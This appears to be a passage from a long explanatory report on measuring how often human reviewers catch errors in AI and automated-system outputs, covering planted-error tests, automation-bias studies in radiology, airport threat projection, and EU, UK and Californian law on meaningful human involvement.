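The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue or habituation, but it could also reflect differences between testers, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have included more people who were careless from the start. Anthropic also does not give the group sizes. If the late group had 100 testers, five refusals would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%.

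Anthropic also ran its automated check on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published totals are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | The automated check blocked the command | The automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those that it allowed. The commands it missed were apparently harder for people to recognize too. If the testers had reviewed everything the check allowed and refused commands at the same rate, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6% instead of 89.0%. For a company that hopes a human will catch what its automated check misses, this is more worrying than the 13.6%.

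The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no projects of their own to lose. Some may have assumed that nothing there could do damage and paid less attention, as some developers do when an agent works in a sandbox. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which should have made them more careful. It is also unclear how well they understood the commands, since they are "paid professional testers" in the text but "paid developers" in the caption of Anthropic's chart.

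Anthropic published these figures while promoting the automated check, and it gave no false override rate for either the check or the testers. The figures can't be judged without those rates, because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. As a rough guess, if the testers refused harmless commands as often as ordinary users refuse prompts, about 3% of the time, their d′ was about 0.8. That would mean they had only a limited ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones.

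In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the task they had set. The 34 participants who had to approve every action refused 59.6% of the overreaching actions and 5.9% of the actions the task required, which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

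The participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers because they saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language. Their mistakes were also less clear-cut. Someone who approves $12 of travel insurance she never asked for may want it, so some "misses" may have been reasonable decisions. The catch rate varied widely with the type of action. Only 12% of participants refused to let the assistant call the airport, but 79% refused to let it post publicly that they were travelling.

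### Rare errors are easier to miss

Another difference is that more than a third of the actions in Yan's study were planted errors. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when 1% did.

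In these experiments the image stays on the screen until the person moves on, whereas Bainbridge described watching a display for a signal that might come and go. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner and to want more evidence before they report a target. Some researchers also attribute some misses to motor errors, in which the hand gives the usual answer out of habit. A reviewer who clicks "confirm" 400 times a month runs the same risk.

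Evans and colleagues found a similar pattern among experts. Only three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. The 100 planted cases, half of them cancers, raised the share of cancers in the hospital's screening work to about 1%, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single session and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed during routine screening were found by all six.

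False alarms were more common in the session, at 27% compared with 20%, though the difference could be due to chance. In signal detection terms, the criterion fell from about 0.16 to −0.28, so the radiologists needed less evidence to call a case suspicious. Their d′ also rose, from about 1.4 to 1.8. The setting changed along with prevalence, because the session took place in a laboratory with no patients waiting for results. Evans and colleagues doubt that this explains the improvement, since they would expect radiologists to try harder with real patients. They could not have tested high prevalence in the clinic, because the staff would immediately have noticed so many cancers.

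A test packed with errors tends to make reviewers look better than they are. Ruth sees about four wrong recommendations among 400 a month. One or two planted errors would hardly change that, but 40 would bring the total to about 44, and she would probably become more suspicious of every file.

### False threats at airports

Airports plant fake threats in X-ray images of passengers' bags partly to make screeners more suspicious. In this practice, called threat image projection, software inserts the image of a bomb, gun or knife into some of the bag images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that this makes threats less rare, gives screeners feedback and measures their performance. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to stop screening until they have had more training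 and passed a test.

Screeners at the airport in the study caught 88% of the planted threats. Planting threats makes screeners more alert, but they should stay that alert as long as the airport keeps doing it, so the low-prevalence effect is a weaker objection here than it would be to a one-off test. A more serious problem is that some planted threats look fake. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged 34% unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object or was lying at an odd angle. In others, it was somewhere that no terrorist would put it, such as on top of a small purse.

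Unrealistic threats should be easier to spot, so Riz à Porta and colleagues think the scores probably overstate how many real threats screeners would catch. A rough calculation limits how much these images could have inflated the score. Even if screeners caught every unrealistic threat, they must still have caught about 82% of the others to reach 88% overall:

(0.88 − 0.34) / 0.66 ≈ 0.82

Real bombs might look unlike anything in the software's library, so screeners might not catch 82% of them. The scores are more useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on planted threats also do well on a separate certification test. The airport could make the test more realistic by putting more threats inside bags. Screeners found something unrealistic in 65% of the images with a threat among loose items in a tray, but in 8% of those with a threat in a bag.

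### Wrong advice about mammograms

Medical researchers have planted wrong AI outputs in laboratory tests. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported the experiment with 27 radiologists described earlier. Each radiologist first read ten mammograms with correct suggestions, which made the supposed AI system look credible. They then read 40 more, 12 of them with wrong suggestions. The experiment did not show how well they would have read those 12 mammograms without advice.

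In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the UK's breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The planted errors were 14 cancers the system had missed and 14 normal cases it had wrongly marked as suspicious. Readers' median sensitivity to those 14 cancers fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

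*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test of 20 trainee radiologists. The trainees read descriptions of invented cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, and recommended what to do next.

| Study | Reviewers | Comparison | With wrong AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced | 79.7% with correct AI output | 19.8% |
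| Dratsch and colleagues | Moderately experienced | 81.3% with correct AI output | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced | 82.3% with correct AI output | 45.5% |
| Taib and colleagues | Screening readers, on cancers the AI missed | 71% without AI | 39% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early-stage trainees | 77.3% with correct AI output | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Advanced trainees | 90.7% with correct AI output | 89.3% |

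Wrong advice had almost no effect on the advanced trainees, but it did affect readers with far more experience. One likely reason is that the trainees had the relevant findings in writing, so they could not overlook them. The type of error probably matters too. An expert can dismiss a harmless spot that the AI marks, but if the AI misses a cancer, nothing on the screen points to it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings misled inexperienced readers but had no effect on very experienced ones. Taib's readers correctly cleared 39% of the normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked, compared with 21% without AI.

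An office should plant both kinds of error, such as wrong refusals and wrong approvals, and report the results for each separately. Otherwise it could test its officers only on the kind they find easy to catch.

These laboratory figures don't reliably predict catch rates in ordinary practice. The outputs were wrong 30% of the time in the main part of the Dratsch experiment and 47% of the time in the Taib study. Such frequent errors should have made readers more suspicious than usual, but there were also no patients at risk. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the Dratsch experiment measured responses to a simulated system, not one used in hospitals.

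### How many tests are enough

Ruth would need to catch 29 errors in a row, as calculated earlier, to show with 95% confidence that her catch rate is above 90%. The same method gives an upper limit on her miss rate, m, after she has caught any number of planted errors, n, without missing one:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − m) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small values of m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so m is about 3/n. If she catches all 60 planted errors, her true miss rate could still be as high as 5%.

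| Errors caught without a miss | Approximate limit on the miss rate (3/n) | Exact limit | Time needed at two tests a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 53% | 2 months |
| 10 | 30% | 26% | 5 months |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 15 months |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% | 2½ years |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% | 12½ years |

Most tests therefore show much more about a group than about any one person. The radiologists in the hospital test saw about eight planted cases each, roughly four of them cancers. A radiologist who found all four could still have been missing half the cancers in her other cases. Anthropic's test measured the group precisely, but its vendor could not have used the results to rank the testers, because each faced only one dangerous command.

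An office with ten officers could collect 60 results in three months by pooling its officers' results. But if nine officers caught everything and Daniel caught nothing, the average would still be 90%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% in the morning to 80% in the afternoon, the office would need about 200 planted errors in each period.

Small samples also limit what a manager can fairly do with the results. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that when someone overseeing an AI agent misses a planted error, the organization could give them a break, change their task or retrain them. A break is so minor that one miss may be enough to justify it. Disciplining the reviewer would be much harder to justify, because even someone who catches 90% of planted errors will miss one in ten.

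### Other direct checks

An office can also look for real errors by giving finished files to a second officer without showing her the software's recommendation or the first officer's decision. Suppose her decisions on 3,000 files reveal 24 wrong recommendations, which a third person confirms. If the first officers overrode 18 of the 24, their catch rate on those errors was 75%.

This estimate is too high if both officers tend to miss the same errors. If the files contained six more errors that nobody noticed, the true catch rate was 18 out of 30, or 60%. Blind review is also slower than planting errors. At an error rate of 1%, the second officer has to read about 100 files for each one that contains an error, whereas every planted error tests the reviewer. But blind review uses real errors, some of which may be ones no tester would have invented.

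Review times are much easier to collect than the results of planted-error tests, because the computer already records them for every case. They are most informative at the extremes, since nobody can compare an income with a payslip in one second, but harder to interpret in between. The participants in Yan's study who approved each action spent about 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each, and still stopped most of the planted errors. The software's output can also change how long people take. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Taib's readers took 34 seconds on cases with four or more AI marks and 25 seconds on cases with none.

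Even a closer measure of attention can fail to reveal a large problem. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, Taib's readers fixed their eyes on points in the image 0.44 times a second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. That rate fell by about 6%, while their sensitivity fell by nearly half.

Records of which documents an officer opens are more useful when combined with planted errors. If an officer opened the payslip and still confirmed a planted error, the office could ask her whether she misunderstood the payslip or decided not to object. It should respond differently to each answer.

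Operators need another kind of test, because they have to notice a problem and act in time. In a takeover drill, an instructor creates a fault in a simulator or on a closed track and measures how long the operator takes to notice it, choose a response and carry it out. A car at 30 mph travels about 40 metres in three seconds, so even a correct response can come too late. The slowest responses matter more than the average, because one late takeover can cause a crash even if all the others were quick.

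A drill can also reveal faults in the equipment, such as a stop command that takes ten seconds to reach the vehicle. But an operator who knows when a drill will start will be ready for it, so the instructor has to start it unannounced during an ordinary simulator shift.

### Reviewers who expect a test

People may work more carefully if they know that some of their cases are tests, which is a benefit if the tests never stop. If an office tests its officers for only one month a year, it learns only how they work in that month. It could instead tell them that tests will occur throughout the year without saying when, and use blind review to check whether they catch real errors about as often as planted ones. But expecting to be evaluated does not guarantee care, as Anthropic's testers showed.

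A bigger problem is that reviewers may learn to recognize the tests. An earlier study of airport security reported that screeners identified some planted threats because the images looked artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might then search for signs of a fake image instead of for prohibited items. Benefits officers might notice that every test claimant has a recently created account. An office can check its disguises by asking people who did not prepare the planted files to pick them out of a mixed batch. If they do better than chance, the disguises need more work.

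Penalties for missing planted errors would encourage officers to look for signs that a case is a test and to override any recommendation that looked like one, even if it was correct. This is another reason to count false overrides. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measures of reviewers' behaviour are open to Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Officers would have less reason to game the test if their office used the results mainly to improve its screens and workloads.

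### Errors nobody thought to plant

Even a perfectly disguised test measures only how well officers catch the kinds of error it contains. Suppose officers catch 95% of misread incomes but only 10% of misapplied legal rules, and the software makes both mistakes equally often. Their true catch rate is about 53%, but a test that planted only misread incomes would give a rate of 95%. It might also make their reviews worse, because officers would learn to concentrate on incomes.

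People who are looking for one thing can miss something else that is plainly visible. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule into the last scan, and about 83% of the radiologists did not see it. An officer checking for misread incomes could similarly miss that the software has mixed up two claimants' files, because the officer may have no more reason to expect that error than the radiologists had to expect a gorilla.

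Testers can widen the range of planted errors by drawing on past errors found through appeals, complaints and blind second reviews. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, advises radiologists to write one line whenever they and the software disagree, because after a year these notes will show where the tool fails in their own department. Ruth's office could turn similar notes into planted errors. But the notes would leave out errors on which the officers and the software agreed, so the office would still need someone from outside to look for those.

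## What the law accepts as real human involvement

European, UK and Californian rules on automated decisions don't require planted-error tests, so regulators and courts usually judge human involvement from procedures, records and testimony. They may apply a test of power, which is whether the reviewer had the authority, knowledge and tools to decide differently, or a test of influence, which is whether the reviewer's judgment affected what happened to the person concerned. Daniel would pass a test of power, because he has the same authority and training as Ruth, but he should fail a test of influence in nearly every case he handles. Most laws combine the two tests but give them different weight.

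### Article 22 and token involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan or a benefit would normally qualify. Organizations may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them, or the person explicitly consents, but they need safeguards, such as a way to obtain human intervention.

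European data protection authorities had already addressed Green's worry about nominal reviewers in guidelines they endorsed in 2018. Under these guidelines, an organization cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must consider all the relevant data and have actual influence on the result. In a 2019 blog post, the UK's ICO summarized the European guidance and its own, adding that reviewers must interpret and weigh a recommendation and should not "routinely" apply it.

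The rule makes sense only if "routinely" describes how a reviewer reaches her decisions, not how often they match the software's. The ICO wanted monitoring to flag reviewers who both routinely agreed with a system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). Ruth applies the software's recommendation in 99% of her cases, but that alone would not be enough to flag her, because she could point to the payslips she checked.

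The EDPS goes further and recommends presuming automation wherever people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organization should then treat and oversee the system as if it were acting alone. This is advice on good practice, and the EDPS states that it is not interpreting the law.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The EU's Court of Justice made influence on the decision central in case C-634/21, decided in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had reached her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general explanation but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

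The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that the applicant would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it.

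The Court did not set a percentage for "strongly". Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, of which 200 have scores below its usual cutoff. It refuses 190 of those 200 and approves 770 of the other 800. Its decisions match the scores in 96% of cases, but a lender that approved everyone without looking at the scores would match them in 80%. The relevant figure is the 95% refusal rate among low scorers.

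Even 95% has two possible explanations. The loan officers may refuse anyone below the cutoff, or they may study each applicant's income and debts and find that low scorers can rarely afford the loan. A comparison of applicants on either side of the cutoff would help:

| Applicants | Refused if officers follow the cutoff | Refused if officers weigh each file |
|---|---|---|
| 100 who scored just below the cutoff | 92 | 54 |
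| 100 who scored just above the cutoff | 15 | 51 |

These two groups should have very similar finances, so a jump of 77 percentage points at the cutoff would be strong evidence that the score determined the result, unless some other rule applied at the same point. If officers were weighing each file, refusals should rise gradually as scores fell. A court could make this comparison from the lender's ordinary records, without an experiment.

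A low agreement rate would be stronger evidence for the lender than a high rate would be against it. If the lender approved half of its low scorers, it would be hard to claim that a low score nearly always led to refusal. But the lender might approve low scorers who have a guarantor and refuse all the others without reading their applications. The score would then still have decided the outcome for those without a guarantor.

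The judgment concerned a score that one company produced and another used, so it is less clear how far it applies to an office that relies on its own software. If it does apply, the software's recommendation might count as an automated decision before a reviewer opens the file, even if she then reviews it carefully. The office would then need evidence that its officers used the recommendation as one piece of information among several.

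### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on a test of power. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Article 14 requires the companies that develop these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate in each case, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

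- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* points out that these duties can apply even when a person formally makes the final decision. An employer therefore can't avoid them just by having a manager click "confirm".

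A reviewer who has never disagreed with the system or overridden it can satisfy Article 14, which fits the view that control means being ready to intervene. This is also a weakness, because Daniel might satisfy much of the article too. The Act requires developers to help people stay aware of automation bias, but awareness doesn't necessarily prevent it. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether awareness should be the requirement. They also criticize the Act for focusing on developers, because the reviewer's working conditions, which the employer controls, can cause the bias too.

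The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, although some police and border uses may be exempt. If each person catches 80% of false matches and their errors are independent, together they catch 96%:

1 − 0.2² = 0.96

The EU AI Act requires two people to verify a biometric match separately, but this doesn't make their errors independent. If the same resemblance fools both people, the second check may add almost nothing.

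The EU postponed the duties for the first group of high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review, so no company has yet had to prove compliance with Article 14 for these systems.

It is also unclear what such proof will look like. European standards bodies have been working on standards for the Act, including one on logging, transparency and human oversight. A company that follows an officially recognized standard can be presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. In November 2026, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) still described the Act as offering "limited operational guidance" in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into a checklist of questions for developers of recruitment software, but left quantitative evaluation of the checklist to future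 work.

A checklist can establish that an override button exists and that reviewers have been trained. Langer, Lazar and Baum say that such checks are simple but may miss ineffective oversight, while experiments with real reviewers are more informative but take far more resources. The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it does not require companies to calculate or publish an override rate.

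### The UK test

The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new Articles 22A to 22D took effect on 5 February 2026 and replaced a general ban with permission subject to safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A decision now counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Such decisions can be lawful, but the organization must tell people about them and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

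The Act does not define "meaningful" in detail. Under the regulator's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, March 2026), the reviewer should be able to influence the outcome, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data behind the decision. She should also review the decision at a point where her involvement has "actual impact on the outcome".

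If that last phrase required Ruth to change the result, her involvement might not count as meaningful. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment, contrasts a person who "can exercise real influence" with one who applies the output without considering whether it is appropriate. On this reading, Ruth's involvement is meaningful if she has the power to change the result and considers the case, even if she then confirms a correct recommendation.

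The ICO applies its criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. A person must also review the decision before it takes effect, and designing the system doesn't count as involvement. Retraining faulty scan-reading software therefore gives a hospital a kind of control, but it would not satisfy this test.

Judging each decision separately reveals a lack of real human review that an overall rate can hide. In one of the ICO's examples, a recruitment tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, although a human clicked on each one.

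Suppose this tool recommends inviting 50 green candidates, rejecting 350 red ones and leaving 100 amber ones to the manager. She reads the green candidates' answers carefully and turns down 30 of them. Her override rate is 30 out of 400 recommendations, or 7.5%, which would meet a 5% minimum. But the 350 red candidates were rejected without meaningful human involvement. A colleague who read all 400 applications and agreed with every recommendation would have an override rate of zero and still meet the legal test each time.

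The ICO found that most employers believed their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence it saw indicated that the tools were making some decisions alone. This casts doubt on how organizations describe their own oversight. In a government survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organizations using AI said that they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. The same document suggests that few UK businesses report solely automated decisions because many systems retain some human involvement. Given the recruitment findings, it seems at least as likely that some businesses are mistaken about what their reviewers do.

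The ICO published the guidance as a draft. According to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), the consultation closed on 29 May 2026, the final version was due that summer, and a statutory code was not expected to take effect until 2027. In November, Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described the code as forthcoming. Ministers can also make regulations specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement, so the test could become more precise without a new Act.

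### California's definition

California's privacy regulator has written a shorter test. Its rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. The rules do not apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

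The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. An earlier draft would also have covered software whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but the regulator dropped that provision. The draft might have covered SCHUFA's scores because they influence lenders. The final rules do not cover a loan officer's decision if she properly analyses the score and the rest of the file, however much weight she gives the score.

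In California, real human involvement takes the technology outside these particular rules, whereas in the EU a high-risk system remains subject to oversight duties even when a person makes the final decision. Businesses in California therefore have a stronger reason to appoint reviewers and overstate the work they do, as Green feared. Daniel's review should not count as real involvement, because the reviewer must analyse the output, but someone has to find out that he isn't analysing it.

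| Rule | Power and competence | What the reviewer must do | Override figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Authority and competence to change the decision | Consider the relevant data and have actual influence | Not required |
| SCHUFA judgment | No separate condition | The lender must not draw strongly on the score if it is to fall outside Article 22 | Not required, but useful evidence |
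| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Understanding, training, authority and the ability to override or stop the system | Oversee the system, with no required number of interventions | Not required |
| UK law, with the ICO's draft guidance | Discretion, authority and understanding | Review every decision before it takes effect | Not required |
| California's privacy rules | Ability to interpret the output and authority to change the decision | Analyse the output and other relevant information | Not required |

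The closest thing to an official request for override data is *Human review*, in the ICO's toolkit for auditing AI. The ICO expects organizations to log each override with its reasons, record what reviewers considered, and give them a manageable caseload. Anyone with this log and the total number of outputs could calculate an override rate, but the toolkit does not set a target. It also suggests optional "mystery shopping" exercises, which give reviewers misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

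### Proving that a review took place

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced the largest recent penalty under Article 22, a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for making automated decisions about its drivers and telling them too little about profiling. According to the regulator, no one reviewed the decisions. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system temporarily blocked drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or had low customer ratings. The authority found that the system also permanently removed some drivers whose ratings stayed low.

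CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated in the case, cites a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber disputes part of this, saying that it never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, according to a news report carried by Euronext. Uber has appealed. If the courts consider who decided on the permanent deactivations, records of individual reviews could matter a great deal, but an override rate would be little help.

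In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the decisions, but it had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge those employees had. The court considered their involvement little more than symbolic.

The GDPR makes organizations responsible for demonstrating that they comply with its principles, and the ICO tells them to record how a human took part in each decision. A log of overrides covers only part of this. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a European Commission forum thread that offers opinions, not data, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, her hospital can show that she disagreed, but perhaps not what was on her screen, which version of the model she was using or whether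 she could still have changed the outcome. The problem is greater for a clinician who agreed, since she may have left no reasons.

### A mandatory override metric

Legislators could require organizations to publish their override rates or to reach a minimum rate, but the case for publication is much stronger. Organizations that keep logs can usually calculate the rate easily, and people affected by their decisions rarely have any other information about how reviewers behave. Poland's rate of 0.58% gave outsiders a reason to investigate whether its job counsellors were rubber-stamping profiles, though it did not prove that they were. A sudden change in the rate can also lead a regulator to ask whether the software, the cases or the reviewers have changed.

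A required minimum override rate would make better software harder to use lawfully. If the software were wrong less than 5% of the time, even perfect reviewers could meet a 5% minimum only by overriding correct outputs. An officer who refused a valid claim to meet the quota would not be judging that claim on its merits, even though the quota was meant to guarantee human judgment.

Reviewers could also meet the minimum with trivial overrides, such as changing a payment date by one day. A regulator could try to exclude these, but it would then need to define "trivial", and companies would decide which of their own overrides counted. California's disengagement reports had a similar weakness.

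Publishing override rates can distort behaviour even when no minimum rate is set. Managers may discourage overrides if they fear that a high rate will make the software look bad, or encourage them if they fear accusations of rubber-stamping. Supporters of publication can reply that organizations already pressure reviewers in private, as the Allegheny screeners' experience suggests, and that publication would at least let outsiders see the result. That reply is persuasive only if the organization also publishes how often the software is wrong and how often reviewers override correct outputs.

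The ICO's approach of 2019 offers a more limited use for the figure. A regulator could treat very high agreement as a reason to ask for evidence of genuine assessment, without treating it as proof of a violation. Suppose it investigated every reviewer who made no overrides in 500 cases. If the software is wrong in 1% of cases, a reviewer who catches 90% of its errors and never overrides a correct output has only about a 1% chance of being investigated:

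(1 − 0.01 × 0.9)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.011

If the software is wrong in only 0.1% of cases, the same reviewer has a 64% chance of recording no overrides. The regulator would therefore need to know the software's error rate before deciding how many cases without an override should prompt an investigation. Daniel would escape investigation in either case, because a few claimants in 500 cases would probably have phoned him.
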